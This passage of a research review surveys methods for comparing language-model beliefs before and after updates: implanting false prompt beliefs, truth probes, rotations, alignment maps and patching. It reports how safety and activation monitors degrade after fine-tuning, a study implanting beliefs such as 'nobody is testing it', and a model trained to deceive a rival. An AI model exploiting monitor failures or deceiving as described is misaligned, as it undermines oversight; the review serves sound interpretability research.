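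Pure reversals were still much harder. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled names and what each person was known for until one fitted. This works only if the model recalls the right name and checks it correctly. This approach did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed completely even with 16 attempts, but clearly worse than reading the facts in the prompt.

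### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model to treat a claim in its prompt like something it already knew. They wanted to test how a model behaves when it believes something false, such as that nobody is testing it. Training on synthetic documents can implant such a belief, but each new set of claims requires another training run.

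The researchers assembled about 10,000 false claims and had a language model write documents that treated each one as true. In training, every document followed a prompt that stated the document's claim inside a tag labelled "facts". They then put new claims in the tag and asked the model questions about them. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim and don't mention the tag or the prompt anywhere, including in the model's reasoning.

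Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about claims it wasn't trained on rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of training claims added about ten percentage points. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, but rates were lower on claims from two public datasets.

Part of the rise reflects a change in how the model refers to its source. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Further training that rewarded the model for doing this raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this training may only have taught the model not to mention the tag.

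They therefore also examined the activations with a Jacobian lens. This tool estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's final layer, and uses the estimate to identify words that the middle layer's activations make more likely, whether or not the model writes them. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer based on the claim.

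In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the trained model, the results for a false claim resembled those for a true one. This is evidence against a simple kind of pretence, in which the model goes along with the claim while internally labelling it "false". But the absence of such words doesn't show that the model represents the claim as true. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss the way the trained model registers falsehood. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probe may also have missed signs of falsehood.

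The beliefs were also less robust than those from training on documents about one particular claim. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the prompt-trained model used most kinds of claim nearly as often as a model trained on that claim alone, but it backed down more often when a user said authoritative sources disagreed. It also did worse on claims about events after its original training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt.

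### How much of the gap remains

Reading a fact still has broader effects than plain fine-tuning on it. The difference is now small for conclusions that a model can reach by combining several stored facts, provided it has learned to reason about them first. It remains large for pure reversals. The most capable model in these comparisons was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller in today's leading models.

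Most of the successful remedies have the model draw inferences in context. The model either works out the consequences of the facts before training, so that the weights can store them, or recalls the stored facts and reasons about them when asked a question. This is a good reason to treat reading and training as different kinds of belief change. A model can draw inferences from a text as it reads, while training mainly stores what the training text states explicitly. A fair test of a fine-tuned model should therefore let it reason before it answers.

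Reading a claim and training on it also shouldn't always have the same effect. The original Qwen model usually mentioned that a claim came from its prompt, which is sensible when the claim is that light travels more slowly than sound. Training it to assert such claims as its own knowledge made the effect of reading more like that of training, but also made the model worse at weighing what it reads. The Norvane model may reasonably doubt an announcement pasted into its prompt, but once it accepts that Lind has the job, its credence in a ferry sale should be 0.8 whether it learned about Lind from the prompt or from training. These experiments scored answers as right or wrong, so they can't show whether its credence would be 0.8.

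## How can beliefs be compared between two sets of weights?

Suppose the Norvane model had a credence of 0.55 in a ferry sale before its developer trained it on the news about Lind, and should have a credence of 0.8 afterwards. To find out whether it does, the developer has to measure the same belief in two sets of weights. A probe that reads truth from the activations of one may not work on the other. (Even with fixed weights, a probe's readings can flip when the model takes on a role.)

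If a reading differs after training, the model may have changed its belief, or it may have kept the belief and changed how its activations encode it. The belief and its encoding may also both be unchanged, and the model may only have become more likely to answer differently, perhaps because the training rewarded cautious answers. More than one of these changes can happen at once.

### A truth direction that turns

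Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose that before an update, every statement the model believes has the activations (2, 0) and every statement it disbelieves has (−2, 0). Truth lies along the direction (1, 0). A probe for this direction multiplies each number in a statement's activations by the matching number in (1, 0) and adds the results. This gives 2 for believed statements and −2 for disbelieved ones, so we can treat any reading above 0 as belief. The table shows this probe's readings after four possible updates.

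| Change in the encoding | Believed statements | Disbelieved statements | Old probe's readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 and 0 |
| Half turn | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 and 2 |
| Shift | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 and 1 |

The model's beliefs stay the same in all of these cases. After the quarter turn, truth lies along (0, 1), so the old probe can't distinguish believed statements from disbelieved ones, but a new probe fitted to the updated model would work perfectly. After the half turn, the old probe classifies believed statements as disbelieved and disbelieved ones as believed. After the shift, it still ranks believed statements above disbelieved ones, but it classifies both as believed.

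A real change in belief usually affects only a few statements. If the model learns that Lind has replaced Reyes, "Reyes runs Norvane" moves from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), while "Paris is the capital of France" stays where it was. A researcher can therefore test the probe on settled facts unrelated to the update.

Encodings rotate during real training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares two checkpoints of the small model Pythia-70M, 140,000 training steps apart. A description of one layer's activations made for one checkpoint accounted for 91% of their variation in that checkpoint. In the other checkpoint, it did worse than guessing the average activation, but after a suitable rotation it accounted for 73% of the variation.

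Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 more training steps. A map from the new activations to the old ones fully restored the probes' accuracy, so the models still had the information. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the training had also stretched the activations.

### Asking both models the same questions

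The simplest comparison is to ask both models the same questions in the same words. This measures what users will notice, but it can't distinguish a change of belief from a change in what the model is willing to say.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can change what a model produces long before it changes what the model represents. The researchers trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every hidden symbol had several interchangeable forms, much like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only half of the forms. The networks soon stopped producing the missing forms, but they still represented those forms in almost the same way as the remaining ones and could still use them in a text to predict what came next. These abilities declined only after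 orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one gave similar results.

The changes in outputs and representations also depended differently on the learning rate, or step size. Halving the learning rate would roughly double the time until the outputs change, but quadruple the time until the representations do. So if a developer wants to compare beliefs before and after an update, a short update with small steps should disturb the encoding least.

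A grammar contains no claims to believe, but something similar could happen to the Norvane model. If the new training text never mentions Reyes, the model might stop naming her but still represent her as chief executive, and a researcher could not tell this from its answers alone.

### Keeping the old probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, and then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals. Duan scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory lowered the score by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter did so in 43%. Across all the updates, the score fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for the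 personal data probe and 8% for the refusal probe. None of these probes measured truth, so we can't assume that a truth probe would fail equally often.

A probe that still ranks statements well after a model is updated may give scores that are too high or too low. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a safety probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then used the same probe and threshold on an updated version of the model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged either at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose to 15%. The AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.006.

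This is a serious problem for measuring credences. If a probe's reading for a ferry sale rises from 0.55 to 0.8 after an update, its readings for everything else may have risen too. One remedy is to compare each reading with those for statements already known to be true or false. In the shifted example above, a statement with a reading of 4 is three quarters of the way from the false statements at 1 to the true ones at 5. Sturgeon and colleagues used such a scale to compare models trained on different personas. Shire and Kim's results suggest that this kind of correction often works. In about 90% of 63 comparisons, the mean and spread of the new scores were enough to predict the new rate of false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. But a position on this scale still isn't a credence, because the model may not consider a statement halfway between true and false 50% likely.

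Reusing an old probe is probably safer between two versions of a finished chatbot than between a base model and a chatbot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at several stages of OLMo models' training to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The probes' directions were nearly identical at all three stages of chatbot training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between these directions and the base model's was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

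Two probes can give the same readings even when their cosine similarity is low. If all the activations lie on the first axis, probes for (1, 0) and (1, 5) give identical readings, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.2, because they differ only in a dimension where the activations never vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a measure that gives little weight to such dimensions. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes carried over from one kind of statement to another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The paper compared probes within one model, but the same correction makes sense between checkpoints.

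### Fitting a new probe

When an old probe fails, a researcher can fit a new one to the updated model. In Duan's tests, new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without destroying it. New probes also did badly when Dingeto trained models to bring their activations closer to an imperfect reconstruction of those activations, so the same test can reveal a real loss of information.

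But a new probe may find information that the model no longer uses. Suppose that after an update, the model's later layers read only the first axis, where "Reyes runs Norvane" now counts as false, while a trace of the old belief remains on the second axis. A newly fitted probe could detect this trace and show no change. The trace isn't a belief, though, because a belief has to help determine what the model outputs.

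*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of such a gap between information and output. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's accuracy at recalling an obligation from its context fell from 59% to 51%, but the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. As the paper notes, the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed the same.

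Refitted probes can also become more accurate for reasons other than better beliefs. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of truth probes on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the released base model. The model surely learned more facts in that time, but it may also have started to encode them in a way that a simple probe can read more easily.

Refitting can also change what the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model has to report a secret digit, 0 or 1, correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to deceive the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it was almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000.

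With an ally, the true digit and the intended output are always the same, so the ally conversations can't determine which of them the probe learns to detect. The first probe apparently detected the intended output, and its backwards result looks just like a half turn in the encoding of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion in probes that tracked whether an answer followed instructions.

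Jayabahu also tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 versions of the instructions, fitting a new probe for each. With rivals, the new probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same conversations, though both were perfect with allies. The weights were identical throughout, so this variation didn't come from training. The fixed probe isn't always better. When a different model had to infer the digit instead of reading it in the prompt, a fixed probe's score fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

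Training a probe to tell the old model's activations from the new model's is not a good test of whether beliefs changed, because fine-tuning changes activations in a recognizable way whatever the text is about. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers, and probes could separate their activations almost perfectly. But probes could also separate two models trained on different random samples of unrelated text, with scores of 0.99 to 1.00. The supposed direction for dishonesty also scored only 0.52 to 0.59 when Zolfaghari rephrased the questions.

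### Translating one model's activations into another's

With alignment, researchers can keep using the old probe after the encoding has changed. They run the same sentences through both models and calculate a map that moves the new activations as close as possible to the old ones. They don't need to know which sentences are true. After the quarter turn in the example, the map would move (0, 2) back to (2, 0), and the old probe would work again.

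Duan found that alignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost score or brought the score above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that alignment preserved the ranking of the readings but not their level. With one common type of map, the rate of false alarms was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

A map that fits the activations better can make the probe worse. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) reports this result for probes moved between six models from four families. On neutral sentences, the average cosine similarity between translated and actual activations was 0.60 with a plain rotation and 0.68 with a more flexible map, but the probes scored 0.88 with the rotation and 0.85 with the flexible map. More complicated maps, including small neural networks, also fitted better but gave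 lower probe scores.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, ordinary text gives the first ten times the standard deviation of the second, and truth lies along the second. A map that reproduces the first dimension exactly and flattens the second to zero would still account for 99% of the variance (100 parts out of 101), but the old probe would get no signal. Alpman and Altun found a milder version of this. Unlike a rotation, which can't shrink any direction, the flexible maps shrank the less variable directions much more than the others, and those directions contained part of what the probes needed.

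Fitting the map can also erase the change of belief that the developer wants to measure. If many of the sentences used to fit it are about Norvane's management, a flexible map may learn to carry the new activations for "Reyes runs Norvane" back to where the old ones were. The sentences should therefore come from subjects that the update didn't touch.

A probe that still fails after alignment may reflect a real difference between the models. Alpman and Altun's sycophancy probes were meant to predict when a model would abandon its own answer to agree with a user. Their scores fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and those of a simpler kind of probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the drop occurred because the models gave in to users on different questions, a difference that no translation of activations should remove.

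### What chatbot training preserved in Llama 3.1

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of how models represent truth before and after chatbot training. Its main tests used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the finished Instruct model, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt gave the model two true and two false statements, correctly labelled, and then a new statement to judge. The researchers found a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They tested each probe on a kind of statement they had not used to fit it.

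The table shows how often probes gave the right verdict from the Instruct model's activations.

| Statements about | Instruct model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

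The two probes never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points, and the base model's probe was better on half of the sets. On the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the largest difference was 2.2 points. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction switched the tuned models' verdicts about as effectively as using their own directions.

Du and colleagues then swapped activations, a method called patching. Within one model, they recorded the activations for a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then ran the model on "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced one activation with the recorded one. If the model's answer changed from "false" to "true", the recorded activation must have contained information that the model used. Patching has this advantage over probes, which can detect information that has no effect on the answer. Swaps affected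 the answer in nearly the same places in the base and tuned models, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

Swaps between models were more lopsided. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning seems to have kept the old representations usable and added new ones, since rotating the whole encoding would have made swaps fail in both directions. This may help explain why developers can add a change learned on a base model to a finished chatbot.

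It also means that a base model's probe could miss a belief that the tuned model encodes in a new way. Du and colleagues checked facts from the fine-tuning data and got similar results, but the base model may already have known many of those facts, whereas it would not have known about Lind's appointment.

The direction for refusing harmful requests did not carry over as well. The Instruct model refused all harmless requests when the researchers added its own refusal direction to its activations, but only 8% when they added the base model's direction. It still refused 95% of harmful requests after they removed the base model's direction, compared with 1% after they removed its own. The result was less clear for the model with only supervised fine-tuning, which refused 85% of harmless requests when they added the base model's direction. The fact that a truth probe transfers well therefore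 does not show how well a probe for another property will transfer.

The result for truth has limits too. Two models can each judge 95% of statements correctly and still disagree on up to 10% of them, so similar accuracy doesn't show that particular beliefs stayed the same. The researchers also recorded activations when the models were about to answer "true" or "false", and the task always required the correct verdict. Jayabahu's work shows that a probe fitted in such conditions may detect the intended output instead of truth.

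### Several kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested whether a single direction works for different kinds of truth. They fitted probes on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and on sycophantic cases, in which a model changed a correct or incorrect answer to agree with a user. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on any of the first five kinds worked well on the other four but nearly failed on the sycophantic cases. A probe fitted on all the data together worked on every kind, so they shared a direction that the narrower probes had not found.

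Chatbot training seems to have widened the gap. Probes fitted on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chatbot versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that training moves the representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of truthfulness, which may help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than base models. A developer who checked only statements about cities would miss this change.

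However, the truth probe may score lower on chatbots because their beliefs differ from those of base models. The researchers took a model's first answer as its belief and counted a later switch as a lie. But the user in these prompts claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, before giving an answer, so a model might reasonably have deferred and changed its belief. If chatbots do this more than base models, a truth probe that rates the new answer as true is working correctly despite its lower score. The probe fitted on everything can't rule this out, because it learned from the researchers' labels which answers to count as lies.

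Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B also give a reason not to equate a shared direction with the model's beliefs. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers slightly more when added, while the shared direction made it favour them slightly less. The shared direction may be a useful summary of several narrower ones that the model actually uses.

Training can also change how one representation is related to another. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines models that check claims posted by people with different jobs. Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage of training, and the direction for social status stayed largely the same. In the base model, that direction pointed partly away from "false", which fits its more lenient verdicts. This link disappeared with supervised fine-tuning, and the effect of the poster's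 job on the verdicts reversed. A probe for status alone would have shown almost no change, even though the model had started to use that information differently.

### Working out belief and meaning together

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked how an interpreter could come to understand a complete stranger. Chalmers describes their project, called radical interpretation, as a forerunner of his own proposal for interpreting AI systems. Davidson's interpreter observes only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis's knows all the physical facts about the stranger and has to work out the stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. For a language model, the physical facts would include its weights and activations.

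The interpreter can't settle these one at a time. If Karl says a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining. But if he says it under a clear sky, he may have a false belief, he may mean something else by it, or he may want to mislead. The interpreter can't ask him to explain either, because, as *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) points out, they have no shared language.

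Lewis's three unknowns correspond closely to the three sources of a changed reading. A new encoding is like a change in what Karl's words mean, and a new readiness to give certain answers is like a change in what he wants to say. In the half-turn example, an old probe's readings all reverse, as they would if the encoding had stayed fixed and the model had come to disbelieve everything it once believed. The two-dimensional activations are identical in both cases, so no probe could distinguish them.

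Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which is to interpret a stranger as mostly right about the world. Researchers who fit a truth probe do something similar when they label sentences by whether they are actually true and assume that the model agrees with most of the labels. If the model's truth direction reversed after an update, a refitted probe would therefore treat the reversal as a change in encoding rather than in belief. That is almost always sensible, because ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to make a model reject everything it knows. But charity is less helpful for a single disputed claim, and it would mislead us if training had made the model systematically wrong about a subject.

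A developer has several advantages over Davidson's interpreter. The old and new models share a language, and most of their beliefs should agree. The developer can also save checkpoints during the update. If the encoding rotates gradually, a refitted probe will stay accurate at every checkpoint while its direction moves from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0). If the model instead reverses its beliefs one by one, the direction will stay the same while statements cross from one side to the other, and around the halfway point no direction will separate true statements from false ones. The developer would be unable to tell the two cases apart only if the reversal happened suddenly between two checkpoints.

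How the model uses a representation is further evidence. Suppose the readings for "Norvane's head office is in Bergen" reverse, but the model still addresses letters to Bergen and recommends hotels there. The simplest explanation is that the encoding changed and the belief did not. This inference also assumes that the model's aim isn't to role-play, since a role-playing model might do the same. Du and colleagues' swaps have a related limit. If an activation from the new model has no effect in the old one, the old model may be unable to use it, or the activation may never have represented the claim.

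### A combined comparison

For the Norvane update, the developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before training, choose three sets of questions: some whose answers should change, some about Norvane whose answers shouldn't, and settled facts about unrelated subjects. Include negations and cases where a user pushes for a wrong answer.
2. Ask both models all the questions, in several wordings, and also give them tasks that depend on the answers. Let both models reason first.
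3. Fit a probe to the old model on examples where the true answer and the intended output sometimes differ. Keep it fixed, and test it on the settled facts in the new model.
4. If its readings have only shifted, rescale them using the settled facts. If it no longer works, try a rotation fitted on neutral text, and compare the result with a refitted probe.
5. Swap activations for the disputed claims in both directions, and check whether the model's answers and decisions change.
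6. Repeat the measurements on a copy of the old model that has had the same amount of training on unrelated text. Any change that also appears in the copy isn't a response to the news about Lind.

If the old model said that Reyes runs Norvane and the new one says that Lind does, the results might fall into one of these patterns:

| Model's answers and decisions | Old probe on settled facts | Reading for "Reyes runs Norvane" | Likeliest explanation |
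|---|---|---|---|
| Both now fit Lind | Still works | Falls | The belief changed |
| Answers name Lind, but decisions still fit Reyes | Still works | Stays high | The model became readier to say "Lind" |
| Both still fit Reyes | Fails until rotated | Stays high after rotation | The encoding changed, and the update failed |

Real results will often be less consistent. A model might name Lind, draft some letters to Reyes, and give a reading between the two. None of the experiments described here combined all six steps, so nobody knows how often the methods would agree.

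Even if they did agree, the developer would have only a rough estimate of the model's credence in a ferry sale. A rescaled reading can show that the model now considers a sale more likely relative to other claims, but not whether its credence is 0.7 or 0.8. Repeated questions and bets might make the estimate more precise, if the update hasn't changed how the model reports its confidence.

The procedure also depends on the model encoding the truth of settled facts in the same way as the truth of the disputed claim. This is a fair assumption for a chief executive's name. It is much weaker for moral questions or for what a model believes about itself, where people dispute the right answers and training may have added new representations. On these subjects, all the evidence may fit a change in the model's beliefs and a change in what it means by its words equally well.
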